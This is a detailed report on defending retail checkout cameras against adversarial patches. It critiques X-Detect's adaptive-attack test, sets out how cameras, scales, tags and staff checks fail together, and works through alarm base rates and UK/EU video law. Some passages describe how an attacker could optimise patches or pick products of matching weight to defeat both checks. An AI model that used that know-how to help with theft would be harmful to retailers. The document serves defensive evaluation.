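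The cut-out check on its own detected 94% to 98% of successful attacks but also flagged about 30% of ordinary videos. Hofman and colleagues suggest it for a company that puts revenue first. Few shops could accept that many false alerts, and the vote detected nearly as many attacks with far fewer false alerts.

The trial also doesn't show whether X-Detect can catch hiding attacks, because every attack left a box around the product. Its twenty products needed only 200 stored examples, but 11,000 products would need 110,000 and would include many more look-alikes.

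Hofman and colleagues add that a thief who repeats the attack becomes much easier to catch. If X-Detect misses 15% of attacks and the errors are independent, a thief who steals three items has a 0.3% chance of going unnoticed each time. But a thief would probably reuse a patch that had already worked, perhaps on the same product, in which case the errors would not be independent.

### Whether an informed attacker could evade X-Detect

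Hofman and colleagues also designed three adaptive attacks, one against each check and one against both together. None of the attacks converged when they used X-Detect's real settings, meaning the search never found a patch that both fooled the detector and avoided an alert. The team then relaxed the settings to obtain patches to test. X-Detect still detected most of the successful ones, and they conclude that evasion "is not possible".

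The results don't support that conclusion. The text gives a detection rate of at least 92%, but the table of results includes several rates of 90%. Some patches therefore evaded the defence even in this test. A failed search also doesn't prove that no patch would work, since a better method might find one.

The adaptive attacks seem weak compared with the ordinary patches. An attacker who knows the defence can always use a patch made without that knowledge, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as an ordinary patch. The table gives the share of all attempts that changed the name the model gave the product without triggering an alert, calculated from the published rates.

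| Defence | Ordinary patches, detector fully known | Adaptive patches aimed at this defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out check | 1.6% | 0% |
| Altered copies | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| Vote | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| Two-stage version | 9.6% | 5.3% |

In three of the four cases, knowing the defence made the attack less successful, probably because the cut-out check is hard to optimise against. A search for a patch works best when a small change to a pixel produces a small change in the score. The cut-out check counts matching details, and this count stays the same for many small changes and then jumps, which gives the search little guidance. An effective patch may still exist, even though it is harder to compute. PAD's good results in the benchmark don't rule one out either.

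A stronger test would need a team that did not build the defence and would gain from breaking it. The team should have the real settings and access to every part of the system. Their search for adversarial patches should aim for the result a thief wants, a wrong price and no alert. If a step in the defence gives the search no guidance, the testers can replace that step with a smoother approximation during the search, or use a method that relies only on the system's outputs. They should then test every resulting patch on the unmodified defence.

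Two checks would reveal a weak attack. The adaptive patches should succeed at least as often as the ordinary ones, and success should rise with the permitted patch size. With no size limit, an attacker could cover the whole package with a picture of another product, so if the attack still fails, the fault is probably in the test. The team should also keep searching for patches until more search time no longer improves the attack, and report how many products, patches and separate attempts it used.

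### Speed on shop hardware

A web search found no published timings for any of these defences on a till or trolley computer, only on laboratory machines. X-Detect takes about 0.4 seconds per video on a server graphics card. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre card. Zhou and colleagues took 34 hours to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on one high-end desktop card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. PAD takes from about half a minute to over a minute per image, depending on the study.

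If the shop's computer were ten times slower than the laboratory's, NutNet would take 0.7 seconds, X-Detect 4 seconds and MRCert 24 seconds. None could keep up with a camera that records ten frames a second, which leaves 0.1 seconds per frame. But a shop doesn't need to check every frame. For an altering attack, it may be enough to check each item once, after the detector has assigned it a name. In a hiding attack, there may be no detected item to trigger the check, so the software would need another signal, such as a hand entering the trolley.

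Sending images to a server allows the use of a faster graphics card, but it adds network delay and stops working if the connection fails. The vendor should therefore measure the total time from the item's arrival to the alert, using the hardware it will install and with several tills or trolleys in use at once.

### The choice for a small shop and for a large chain

A small shop will usually buy a finished system and can't retrain the model. If barcodes set its prices, a patch alone can't make a product cheaper, so a special patch defence is hard to justify. The shop should ask the vendor how the system handles ordinary stickers and partly covered labels.

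If the camera sets the price, the shop should prefer a system that compares two answers before charging for expensive goods. The shop needs three figures from the vendor: the share of attacks that change the item's name without triggering an alert, the false positive rate on goods like those it sells, and the time per item on the supplied hardware. If the vendor can't provide them, the shop can exclude its most expensive goods from camera-only pricing.

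A large chain has more options because it has its own images, engineers and influence over vendors. It can start by adding partly covered and adversarially altered images of its weak products to the training set, which doesn't slow down the tills. It can then run a comparison check once per item and record the alerts for a few weeks without showing them to staff. This would show how often the two answers differ on honest purchases before any customer sees a prompt.

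Slower tools can run overnight on saved video from disputed transactions or from a random sample. Ma and colleagues recommend DisPatch for offline use. A certified classifier is worth trying for a few expensive products that look clearly different from everything else, at tills where the camera films one item at a time.

The chain should also pay for an independent adaptive test and repeat it after any major change to the detector or the defence. The wine and milk example shows how to convert the test result into a financial loss. A patch that makes the model identify a €20.00 bottle as a €1.20 carton in 80% of attempts costs the shop an average of €15.04 per attempt. If a defence reduces the share of attempts that both change the identification and avoid an alert to 6.4%, and staff correct every transaction that raises an alert, the average loss falls to €1.20. That saves €13.84 per attempt,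 but the shop pays for the defence even if nobody attacks the system.

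## Checking the camera against scales, tags, sales records and staff

An adversarial patch changes what a camera records but not the weight of a bottle, the barcode the shopper scanned or what an employee finds in the bag. Shops can therefore catch many vision errors without changing the model, by comparing its output with information from another source. These checks also have weaknesses, which matter most to a shop when they affect the same items as the camera's errors.

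### Weight at the till and on the shelf

A self-checkout with a weight check has a scale under the bagging area, and its software compares the measured weight with the total stored weight of the scanned items. If a shopper scans a milk barcode for a bottle of wine, and a patch makes the camera misread the wine as milk, the weight check still catches the switch when the milk should weigh 1,030 grams and the wine weighs 1,250. It also catches an unscanned item that the camera missed, as long as the shopper puts it in the bagging area.

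*Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (Beck, 2022) surveyed 93 retailers in 25 countries and found that weight checks were the most common defence at fixed self-checkouts, used by 71% of grocery retailers. Retailers also ranked weight checks as the most effective defence, though Beck warns that these rankings are opinions, not necessarily based on evaluations. ECR Retail Loss describes a case study in which stores with self-checkout but no weight check had losses 147% higher than stores without self-checkout. It gives no matching figure for stores with weight checks, so the result doesn't show how much the checks reduced losses.

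The weight check fails when two products weigh about the same. Packaged food often comes in round weights such as 500 grams, so a €9.00 pack of coffee may weigh nearly the same as a €1.00 pack of something else. ECR Retail Loss lists swaps between products of similar weight among the known ways of underpaying. At a produce scale, weight can't confirm the product's identity, because 600 grams is as plausible for grapes as for onions.

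According to ECR Retail Loss, some shops set the scale to tolerate one or more unscanned items. They have reason to, since the weight check raises many false alerts when the stored weights are out of date. Retail TouchPoints' *How Computer Vision is Reducing Shrink and Reshaping Store Operations* reports that store teams begin to ignore weight alerts because so many are false.

A shelf sensor measures weight where the shopper picks up the product. If a shelf of 330-gram cans becomes 660 grams lighter, somebody has taken two cans, even if a sticker causes the camera to misidentify them. But because the sensor measures only a change in weight at one place, it can't determine which of two shoppers took the cans, and it gives a misleading reading if somebody puts a different product of similar weight back in the gap. The British frozen-food chain Iceland tried weighted shelves before it turned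 to cameras, according to The Retail Bulletin's *Iceland partners with SAI, leveraging its AI Visual Language Model*, which doesn't report how well the shelves worked.

### Radio tags

A radio tag (RFID) contains a chip that returns an identifying number when a reader sends it a signal. The reader works without a view of the product, so a patch or a covered label has no effect on it. However, the number identifies the tag, not the product. If somebody removes the tag, the reader detects nothing. If somebody moves a tag from a cheap product to an expensive one, the system registers the cheap product, as it would with a switched barcode.

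The larger obstacle in food shops is that every item needs a tag. Beck found very few retailers with self-checkouts that read radio tags, and explains that tagging products thoroughly enough is difficult in many grocery formats. Cost is probably part of the reason. A 5-cent tag would add 10% to the price of a 50-cent yoghurt but only about 0.1% to that of a €40 shirt. Amazon offers checkout lanes with radio tags for stadiums, events and temporary shops, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*.

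### Comparing the image with the scan

In Beck's survey, few retailers regularly used software that compares video with the till's record. But 53% of the grocery retailers were testing or planning software to detect missed scans, and 41% were testing or planning software to recognise products.

The effect of a patch on this comparison depends on what the system does when the camera finds nothing. A patch that hides an item prevents a missed-scan alert, but ECR Retail Loss describes a different check at produce scales. When a shopper weighs grapes but selects onions on the screen, the software looks for onions in the image and raises an alert if it doesn't find any. Hiding the grapes doesn't prevent this alert, because the software still finds no onions. The shopper would have to make the model recognize the grapes as onions, and in the mock-store experiments such altering attacks succeeded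 far less often than hiding attacks.

That design creates more false alerts when the image is poor, because a blurred bag of real onions also fails the check. ECR Retail Loss adds that a store may have up to 50,000 items and that shoppers have little patience for delays.

The camera and the till can also both record a sale accurately and still miss a theft. In an example from Grocery Gazette's *The loss prevention data retailers need*, a shopper hides an expensive item inside a container and scans only the container. The camera films a normal transaction and the till balances. The article presents this as a reason to use aisle cameras, which are sold by Trigo, the supplier it features. A weight check could also reveal the theft, because the container would be too heavy.

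### Asking the shopper

A mismatch often triggers an on-screen prompt, and Tesco's self-checkouts also replay the missed scan. OECD's *Tesco rolls out AI-powered 'VAR' cameras at self-checkouts to curb theft* (2025) reports that some customers mocked the replays by comparing them to football's video referee, and a few refused to use the machines.

Prompts work well for mistakes because an honest shopper wants to correct them. They work less well against a thief, who can scan the item when prompted, apologise and try again another day. An attacker can also use the prompt, or its absence, to learn whether a patch worked. A shop can reduce this risk by recording repeated prompts for the same product and sending some of them to an attendant without showing the shopper why.

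A prompt also can't correct an error that no part of the system has detected. If a patch hides an unscanned bottle from the camera and there is no scale, the shopper sees the ordinary payment screen.

### Checking baskets and closing the exit

In a basket check, an employee compares some or all of a shopper's goods with the list of scanned items. The employee can still recognize a wine bottle with a sticker on it. But rescanning a switched barcode brings up the same wrong product, so the employee also has to compare the name on the screen with the item.

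Partial checks miss most errors. Suppose a basket of 40 items contains one wrong item and the employee checks five at random. The chance of finding it is 5 in 40, or 12.5%. If the shop checks 12% of baskets, the overall chance is

0.12 × 0.125 = 0.015, or 1.5%

In the 2018 study by ECR Retail Loss, retailers partially checked 12% of the transactions in which shoppers had scanned goods with a handheld device, about 17 million checks in all. The estimated net loss was 0.31% of these sales based on the partial checks, but 3.88%, more than 12 times as much, based on checks of every item in a transaction.

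Using software to choose which baskets to check, instead of choosing at random, can make a small number of checks more effective. Retailers in Beck's survey rated this the most effective control for handheld scanning. But it depends partly on a shopper's history, and 71% of the retailers that offered handheld scanning didn't verify who was registering, so a shopper with a record of errors could register again. Full checks also take time, and Scandit cites a German retailer where a random spot check can take more than two minutes.

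Exit gates stop walkaways by opening only when the shopper scans a receipt or the till records a payment. According to Convenience Store, most software for detecting missed scans isn't designed to catch walkaways. But a gate only checks that a payment took place, so it also opens for the shopper who paid €1.20 for a bottle of wine and has a valid receipt.

Shops also check afterwards for walkaways, in which customers scan a basket but leave without paying. Most of the 18 retailers in ECR Retail Loss's 2025 survey, *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem*, compared video with till data to find them. Those that measured the loss typically put it at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales, but several said they had no reliable data.

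### Just Walk Out and its human reviewers

Amazon's Just Walk Out has no till to compare the camera with, so in stores with both cameras and weight sensors, the two have to check each other. Suppose two shoppers stand at a shelf of 330-gram cans, and one takes two cans in one hand. The cameras can show whose hand reached the shelf but may not show how many cans it holds. The shelf becomes 660 grams lighter, which shows that two cans were taken but not who took them. Together the readings are enough to charge the right shopper for two cans. If the cameras show one can and the scale indicates two, a person or an automated process has to resolve the discrepancy.

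How often people resolved such cases is disputed. The technology publication The Information reported that staff in India had to review about 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sales in 2022. Tabla notes that this figure came from a single unnamed source. An Amazon spokesperson disputed the figure, saying the staff mainly labelled video to train the model but might also validate "a small minority" of visits that the computer vision couldn't settle. In a later statement, quoted in *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, Amazon denied that the system relied on human reviewers "watching from afar".

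Amazon's denial most strongly disputes the claim that people watched shoppers live and worked as remote cashiers. Amazon acknowledges human review after the visit. The two sides still disagree about how much review took place, and neither has published figures that an outsider could check. The share reviewed may also have fallen after 2022.

The difference has a large effect on staffing. If a review took two minutes, checking 70% of the 17.7 million sessions that Amazon counted in a year would take about 413,000 hours, or roughly 230 full-time employees. Checking 5% would take about 16 employees.

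Human review can catch errors caused by patches, because a pattern that misleads a model rarely misleads a person. But this only helps if a reviewer sees the visit. Amazon says staff check visits where the software has low confidence, but an altering attack can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. The misread wine bottle in the first section had a score of 0.83 for milk. To find such errors, a store should also send reviewers a random sample of visits with high scores. Even then, the reviewer usually sees the same video that the model processed, and can't identify an item that never came into view.

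Amazon began removing Just Walk Out from its large American grocery stores in 2024, according to *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024). Amazon says the system suits quick trips for a few items. In January 2026, the company was closing all 72 of its Go and Fresh shops, according to *After Retail Closures, Amazon Pivots on Just Walk Out Technology* (Nawrocki, 2026). These included the 14 remaining Go stores, for which Amazon had developed the system. Amazon continues to sell the technology to other companies (Fortune, 2026).

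Those companies' locations are in five countries, and more than 40 of Amazon's North American warehouses also use the system in their staff breakrooms, according to Amazon's statement in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Just Walk Out tech survives*. None of these accounts links the shop closures to manipulation of the cameras. The move to smaller shops makes checking easier, since a visit with two items gives a reviewer less video to watch and limits the size of any billing error.

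### When two checks fail on the same items

Adding a second check to a camera can reduce missed errors greatly, but only if the second check works on the items that defeat the camera. The general rule is

chance that both fail = chance that vision fails × chance that weight fails when vision has failed

Suppose the camera misses 10% of wrongly scanned items, and the weight check misses 5% of the items the camera flags. If the two checks fail independently, the weight check also misses 5% of the items the camera misses, so both miss 0.5% of wrongly scanned items (0.10 × 0.05). If the weight check instead misses 60% of the items the camera misses, both miss 6% (0.10 × 0.60), twelve times as many.

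| Of 1,000 wrongly scanned items | Independent checks | Linked checks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera flags | 900 | 900 |
| Camera misses | 100 | 100 |
| Weight check also misses | 5 | 60 |
| Weight check's failures overall | 50 (5%) | 105 (10.5%) |

The bottom row shows how a test might miss the problem. In the linked case, the weight check fails on 10.5% of all items, but a test that used only items the camera handles well would measure 5%. Multiplying the two published failure rates would then suggest that 0.5% of wrong scans go unnoticed, when the true figure is 6%.

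Ordinary conditions can make the camera and the scale fail together. Two sizes of the same chocolate bar may look almost identical and differ by only 20 grams, so both the camera and the scale have trouble telling them apart. If the shop stores a product's image and weight in the same record, attaching that record to the wrong product can cause errors in both checks. A bag that covers the item can block the camera's view and also distort the weight reading by resting partly off the scale.

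A thief can create the link on purpose by choosing an expensive product and a cheap one of nearly equal weight before trying to pass one off as the other on camera. The weight check's 5% average then matters little, because the thief has selected the products on which it fails.

If a person reviews only the transactions that the vision model has flagged, they can correct false alerts but can't find missed items in the rest. A second check should therefore start from its own evidence, such as an unexpected weight, or from a random sample.

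Shops can measure whether the weight check tends to fail on the same items as the camera. The tester should collect items and conditions that mislead the camera, including patches if the shop has commissioned them, and run those same items through the weight check. In 60 such placements, the weight check would miss about three if it failed 5% of the time, independently of the camera, and about 36 if its failure rate were near 60%. A test of this size would show the difference, but testing each device on its own set of products would not.

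### What the Leicester results measure

The 2026 study from Leicester provides the best recent figures on how well these defences work in shops. Its loss rates appeared in an earlier section, and its intervention results use several different measures:

| Intervention | Result reported by the University of Leicester | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen prompt | Over 80% corrected | Cases in which a shopper was prompted |
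| Missed-scan detection | 9% reduction | Losses |
| Personal display screen | 12% reduction | Losses |
| Exit gates | 28% reduction at one retailer | Walkaways |

The first figure is much higher because it counts only cases that the system detected. In a hypothetical shop where the camera detects half of all missed scans and shoppers correct 80% of those, the system corrects 40% of all missed scans. If missed scans make up 40% of self-checkout losses, as Inside Retail reported, the system prevents about 16% of self-checkout losses.

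Retailers in Beck's survey who had researched the question attributed an average of 23% of their unknown store losses to self-checkout. A system that removes 16% of self-checkout losses would therefore reduce the whole store's unknown losses by a little under 4%. A vendor could correctly quote 80%, 40%, 16% or 4% for the same system.

The university doesn't specify whether the 9% and 12% reductions apply to self-checkout losses or to losses across the whole store. By Beck's figure, self-checkout accounts for 23% of store losses. A 9% fall in all store losses would then equal a 39% fall in self-checkout losses, if the whole effect occurred there. A 9% fall in self-checkout losses would reduce store losses by only about 2%.

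Personal display screens show shoppers live footage of themselves at the till. They presumably work by reminding people that a camera is present, and a patch can't disable them because they don't have to recognise any product. Their effect is larger than that of missed-scan detection, but the two results may come from different stores, so the difference doesn't prove that a shop should prefer the screens. A shop also can't add the two figures and expect a 21% reduction, because if the screens make shoppers more careful, the software will have fewer errors to find.

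The result for exit gates is hard to reconcile with a second figure. The Grocer reports that store losses fell by 30 to 40 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over the 12 months after gates were installed. In the 2025 survey, walkaways typically cost 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales. If self-checkout handles 41% of a store's sales, walkaways cost 12 to 29 basis points of total sales, and removing 28% of them would save only 3 to 8 basis points.

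Something else must explain the rest of the improvement. This retailer may have had unusually many walkaways, the gates may have discouraged other kinds of theft, or the store may have made other changes in the same year. Data from a single retailer can't separate these effects, so a buyer shouldn't expect 30 basis points from a gate alone.

### The claims of 75% and 80%

Scandit claims the "recovery or deterrence" of more than 75% of losses attributed to self-checkout. A shop can count recovered losses, in which the system flags an item and the shopper then pays for it. Deterred losses are thefts the system discouraged people from attempting, which a shop can only estimate by comparing stores with and without the system. Scandit's announcement describes no such comparison and gives no baseline or time period.

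Another vendor's 75% figure measures how self-checkout errors were resolved. Lenovo, which supplies the servers for Everseen's software at the American chain Kroger, reports that over 75% of self-checkout errors there were corrected without an employee. This is close in meaning to Leicester's 80% for prompts. It doesn't show what share of Kroger's losses disappeared, and it presumably excludes errors the cameras never detected.

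The largest claim is that software from the supplier SAI helped the retailer Iceland deliver "an 80% reduction in loss". The software uses Iceland's existing security cameras to monitor the tills for missed scans and walkaways and the aisles for concealed goods, and sends staff an alert with images within eight seconds. The quoted claim comes from The Retail Bulletin, whose account is the fullest but reads like a press release. The Grocer attributes the figure to SAI, but a web search didn't find it on SAI's or Iceland's website. Andy Edwards, Iceland's head of loss prevention, praises the system in the same articles, but his quoted remarks don't include the figure.

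The articles also disagree about what the 80% figure covers. The Grocer describes it as a fall in losses from theft and reports a rollout to about 200 stores. Retail Systems' *Iceland reduces retail losses by 80 per cent using computer vision* reports the system in over 1,000 stores, but may be confusing the rollout with the size of the whole chain. Mitchell (2026), in *Iceland cuts retail losses 80% with AI theft system*, applies the 80% to "part of its store estate" and reports heavy use in the 100 worst-performing stores.

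Those 100 stores accounted for about a third of Iceland's total losses, according to Edwards. If the 80% reduction applied to all losses in exactly these stores, the whole chain's losses would fall by about 27%, which would still be a very good result.

Installing cameras only in the worst stores can also exaggerate their effect. Suppose stores normally lose 2% of sales, but chance moves each store's result between 1% and 3% from year to year. If the chain installs cameras in the stores that happened to reach 3%, their losses will probably fall by a third the next year, to about 2%, even if the cameras do nothing. A fair test would install the system in a randomly chosen half of the worst stores and compare the two halves over the same months.

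Without a baseline, a time period and comparison stores, the percentages claimed by Scandit and SAI cannot be compared directly with Leicester's 9%. The claims may still be true, and the vendors' systems may do more than those in the Leicester study. SAI's software, for example, covers aisles and entrances as well as tills. A buyer can ask each vendor to restate its result as the change in total store losses as a share of sales, in stores with and without its system.

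### Which checks were built to resist manipulation

Shops introduced most of these checks to deal with mistakes and ordinary theft, though some, such as the patented weight check for barcode switching described earlier, target deliberate deception. The defences designed for patches computed to mislead a model are mainly the model-side tools of the previous section, such as X-Detect. The checks in shops help against patches only because they use evidence that the patch doesn't change.

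| Check | Main purpose | If a patch hides the item | If a patch changes its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale or shelf sensor | Unscanned or wrongly counted items | Usually catches it | Catches it if the weights differ |
| Radio tag | Stock counts and payment | Catches it if the tag is intact | Catches it if the tag is intact |
| On-screen prompt | Honest mistakes | No help unless another check finds the item | No help unless another check disagrees |
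| Full basket check | Mistakes and theft | Catches it | Catches it if the employee looks at the product |
| Exit gate | Walkaways | No help if the shopper paid for something | No help |
| Video review | Uncertain purchases | Catches it if the visit reaches a reviewer | Catches it if the visit reaches a reviewer |

For a patched item, a scale and a full basket check are therefore more useful than a better prompt or a stronger gate. This ranking would change for a shop whose main problem is walkaways.

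Scandit doesn't mention adversarial testing in its announcement, and neither do the articles about SAI's system at Iceland. Press releases rarely describe security tests, so both companies may have done some, and the omission isn't evidence about other vendors. A buyer should ask each vendor how it tested the complete installation. A vendor may have tested its vision model against patches without connecting a scale, or tested the scale only with ordinary products. Neither test would show how often a patched item passes both the camera and the scale.

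## Setting alarm thresholds and handling a suspected case

Whichever checks a shop installs, most of their alarms will probably be false. When the base rate (the share of checked items that have been manipulated) is very low, even a fairly accurate detector is wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a shop's cameras check 10,000 items a day, one of which has an adversarial patch. The two-stage version of X-Detect raises an alarm for 75% of manipulated items (its true positive rate) and 2% of normal ones (its false positive rate). Hofman and colleagues measured these rates when the attacker knew nothing about the shop's model.

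true alarms = 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 a day

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.02 = about 200 a day

share of alarms that are right = 0.75 / 200.73 = 0.37%, or one in 268

An employee who checked every alarm for four days would find three manipulated items and about 800 normal ones. The voting version of X-Detect caught 85% of attacks in the same test but had a 4% false positive rate, so only one alarm in 472 would be for a manipulated item. For half of the alarms to be correct, a detector that catches 75% of attacks would need a false positive rate of about one in 13,000.

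Customers with full trolleys would get most of the false alarms. If each normal item has a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, and errors are independent, a customer with 30 normal items has a 45% chance of at least one.

Nobody knows the real base rate, and it is hard to estimate from the number of alarms. If ten items a day were manipulated instead of one, the expected total would rise from 201 alarms to 207. The total typically varies by about 14 from day to day through chance alone, so the shop wouldn't notice the increase.

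Adding a second check helps much more than slightly improving the first. An alarm multiplies the odds of manipulation by 0.75 / 0.02, or 37.5, raising them from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 267. If a second check has the same rates and its errors are independent, alarms from both raise the odds to about 1 to 7, a probability of 12%. The gain is smaller if the same packaging, such as a shiny wrapper, tends to cause false alarms in both.

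### What a measured rate of zero proves

In the other three non-adaptive scenarios, the two main versions of X-Detect had a false positive rate of 0%. Hofman and colleagues used as many normal videos as attacked ones, which makes 1,700. If the videos are independent and the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarm is (1 − *f*)¹⁷⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

(1 − *f*)¹⁷⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *f* = 0.18%

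At the usual 95% confidence level, a true rate as high as 0.18% is therefore compatible with the result. At 10,000 items a day that would be about 18 false alarms. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit.)

Each result may be based on fewer than 1,700 normal videos. When the attacker knew only the general algorithm, 33% of the attacks succeeded, or about 561 videos, and the two-stage version caught 76% of those. With 1,700 normal videos and no false alarms, its overall accuracy would have been 94%. The published figure is 88%, the plain average of 76% and 100%, so either the two rates were averaged or the test used only as many normal videos as there were successful attacks. With 561 normal videos, the limit on the false-alarm rate would be 0.53%, or 53 false alarms a day.

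The videos are also not independent, because they show 20 products in a single trolley. If every video of a given product gave the same result, 1,700 videos would give no more information than 20, and the limit would be 14%. The real limit is between these extremes, but the published results don't show where.

The trial suggested earlier for large chains, with alarms recorded but not shown to staff, gives a better figure. If 30,000 independent normal items produce no false alarm, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 0.01%, or one a day at this volume. Three days of trading would supply that many items, but spreading the trial over several weeks and stores would include more products, lighting conditions and customers. Someone has to review each alarm, since a real attack could occur during the trial.

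### Setting the threshold by cost

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on what the shop does next. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is right, *G* the amount the response saves if it is, and *C* the cost of the response if it isn't. The response pays for itself when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

The figures below are invented and describe a smart trolley that charges for a €20.00 bottle of wine as if it were a €1.20 carton of milk. A prompt causes a few seconds of delay, while an employee's visit costs wages and causes a longer wait. A thief may ignore the prompt, so a prompt saves less money on average than a visit.

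| Response | Saved if the alarm is right | Cost if it is wrong | Lowest useful probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer to scan the barcode | €9.00 | €0.10 | 1.1% |
| Send an employee to check the item | €18.00 | €1.00 | 5.3% |
| Have security stop the customer | €18.00 | €600.00 | 97% |

Sending an employee is worthwhile at a probability nearly 90 times lower than calling security requires. The threshold also depends on the value of the goods. The University of Leicester puts the average walkaway at €88, and if an employee's visit saved the full amount, it would be worth making at a probability of 1.1%.

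If one alarm in 268 is right, even the prompt loses money in this example, because false alarms cost about €20 a day and the prompt saves €6.75. But some of X-Detect's "false" alarms will be ordinary misreadings that the shop also wants to correct. If one prompt in 20 recovers €2.50 from such a misreading, the shop gains about €25 more a day and the prompts pay for themselves. A shop should therefore record how many alarms led to a corrected price as well as how many revealed an attack.

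The alarm threshold in the software is usually a score, and a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of alarms with that score are correct. The shop can find the actual share of correct alarms by sorting past alarms into score ranges and checking a sample from each. It can then compare thresholds. In this invented example, a self-checkout area has 2,000 transactions a day, 40 of them with a missed scan. A correct alarm saves €2.00 whether the shop responds with a prompt or an employee's visit, while a false alarm costs €0.10 with a prompt and €1.00 with a visit.

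| Threshold | Missed scans flagged | False alarms | Daily result with a prompt | Daily result with a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 100 | €66.00 | −€24.00 |
| Medium | 30 | 30 | €57.00 | €30.00 |
| High | 22 | 4 | €43.60 | €40.00 |

The low threshold is best for prompts and the high one for sending an employee, so the shop could use both.

The cost of a wrongful accusation is the hardest to estimate. According to IBTimes UK, Sainsbury's sent £150 in vouchers to the customer it wrongly removed in August 2026, but that figure excludes the cost of the publicity, the investigation and the lost custom. Hofman and colleagues expect a wrongly accused customer not to come back, and assume that very few customers would use a patch. Raising the invented cost from €600 to €5,000 increases the required probability from 97% to 99.6%, which the detectors described above can't reach at a realistic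 base rate. Even without an exact figure, a shop can conclude that an alarm should never lead straight to an accusation.

### What to do after an alarm

1. **Show a neutral prompt.** The screen asks the customer to scan the item again, or on a trolley without routine scanning, to scan its barcode. The wording should be the same for every alarm and shouldn't mention theft. Scanning the product's own barcode also corrects the price.

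2. **Have an employee check the item.** If the mismatch remains, the employee compares the product with the name on the screen and corrects the bill. If there is an unfamiliar sticker, the employee can offer the customer an identical item from the shelf and keep the one with the sticker. The customer can then pay and leave without answering questions about it.

3. **Preserve the images and scores.** Someone should save everything the diagnostic tests need before the system deletes it, and note what the employee found. Frames that show only the product are usually enough for testing the model. Footage of the customer belongs in a separate file with fewer people allowed to open it.

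4. **Search for repeats across stores.** The search should look for the same product confusion and the same sticker, and doesn't need the customer's face. Suppose a chain's records show that its cameras mistake a certain olive oil for sunflower oil in 5 of every 1,200 readings. In 3,000 readings a week, about 12 such errors are normal, while 60 would need an explanation. If they began in every store on the same day, new packaging or a software update is the likely cause. If they all come from one store, somebody should inspect its shelves and cameras.

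5. **Fix the cause.** The diagnostic tests for a suspect sticker show whether the remedy is a new catalogue entry, more training images, a cleaner lens or a defence against patches. Until the fix is ready, a shop that relies on camera pricing can require a barcode scan for the affected product.

6. **Retest.** The tester runs the saved frames through the corrected system and then makes new placements with the real item. Normal items belong in the retest as well, because a fix that stops the attack may also raise more false alarms. If everything passes, the shop closes the case and deletes any footage it no longer needs.

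The shop should log the result of every alarm, including those that staff dismiss. Without this record, it can't calculate the share of alarms that are correct, and it won't notice if that share falls after an update.

### Why a model's output can't support an accusation

Even a correct alarm shows only that an item was altered. It doesn't show who altered it or what that person intended, and an accusation makes claims about both.

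Hofman and colleagues designed X-Detect to explain its alarms, partly to keep retailers from falsely accusing customers. These explanations can help an employee see that the trolley has misidentified a bottle of wine as a carton of milk, but they don't show who attached the sticker.

Staff can also connect a correct alert with the wrong person, whether the alert comes from a product alarm or from face recognition. In a face-recognition case in January 2026, staff ordered Warren Rajah out of a Sainsbury's store in London and took his shopping. IBTimes UK reports that Facewatch later confirmed he had never been in its face-recognition database. Sainsbury's attributed the mistake to human error.

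Before accusing a customer, a shop should have evidence that goods were not fully paid for, and separate evidence that the customer caused this deliberately, such as clear footage of them switching a label. Someone who wasn't involved in the original check should review both. If there is no evidence of intent, the shop can correct the bill without making an accusation.

### Rules for shop video in the UK, the EU and the US

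In the UK, labelling a record as suspected shoplifting can give a shop extra legal duties. *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, classifies information about suspected shoplifting by an identifiable person as criminal offence data, even without a conviction. To use it, a shop needs a lawful basis and must meet a further legal condition. It also needs a short policy document and, in most cases, an assessment of the risks to the people concerned.

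A record that "the camera and the barcode disagreed" describes a fault without implying that anyone stole. A shop that instead writes "suspected theft" on every alarm would, at the base rate above, create about 200 false records of suspicion a day. Ordinary data protection law still applies to a neutrally worded record if it identifies the customer, and the wording wouldn't help a shop that in fact used the record to track suspects.

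The same guidance allows a shop to give police a short clip of an incident, using a secure method and keeping a record of what it shared. A shop that shares only with the police doesn't need the assessment or the policy document. Warnings to colleagues should contain only known facts and what colleagues need to see, and the shop should remove them when they are no longer needed. The ICO advises against posting pictures of suspected shoplifters on social media.

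ICO's *How can we comply with the data protection principles* tells operators to identify and document a lawful basis for using cameras. It notes that genuine consent is often hard to obtain in public spaces, so a sign at the entrance informs customers but doesn't count as their consent.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to video of identifiable people, even when a store is dealing with theft. The French regulator, CNIL, fined the Paris department store Samaritaine €100,000 in September 2025 for hiding cameras in its stockrooms after thefts there, according to *Hidden cameras*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. The breaches included collecting more data than necessary and failing to involve the company's data protection officer.

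National rules can be stricter. In France, shops may keep recordings for at most one month, according to Midy's (2026) report for the National Assembly, *Rapport sur la proposition de loi*. A chain that takes six weeks to investigate an alarm could lose its evidence. CNIL holds that operators can't add automatic analysis to cameras covered by France's internal security code without a specific law. It defines this analysis broadly, as software that extracts information from a camera's video, so a retailer should ask whether the restriction covers its checkout cameras.

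Midy's report recommends a trial of real-time analysis to prevent theft in shops, and the Assembly's law committee adopted a rewritten bill to allow one. A retailer needs to check whether the bill has become law. It borrows safeguards from France's 2024 Olympics trial, which ended in March 2025. Under those rules, an alert could only draw a person's attention to an event, and couldn't by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. Operators also had to train the staff who saw the alerts and keep a register of what followed each one. The Olympic rules didn't apply to shop theft, but they closely match the procedure above.

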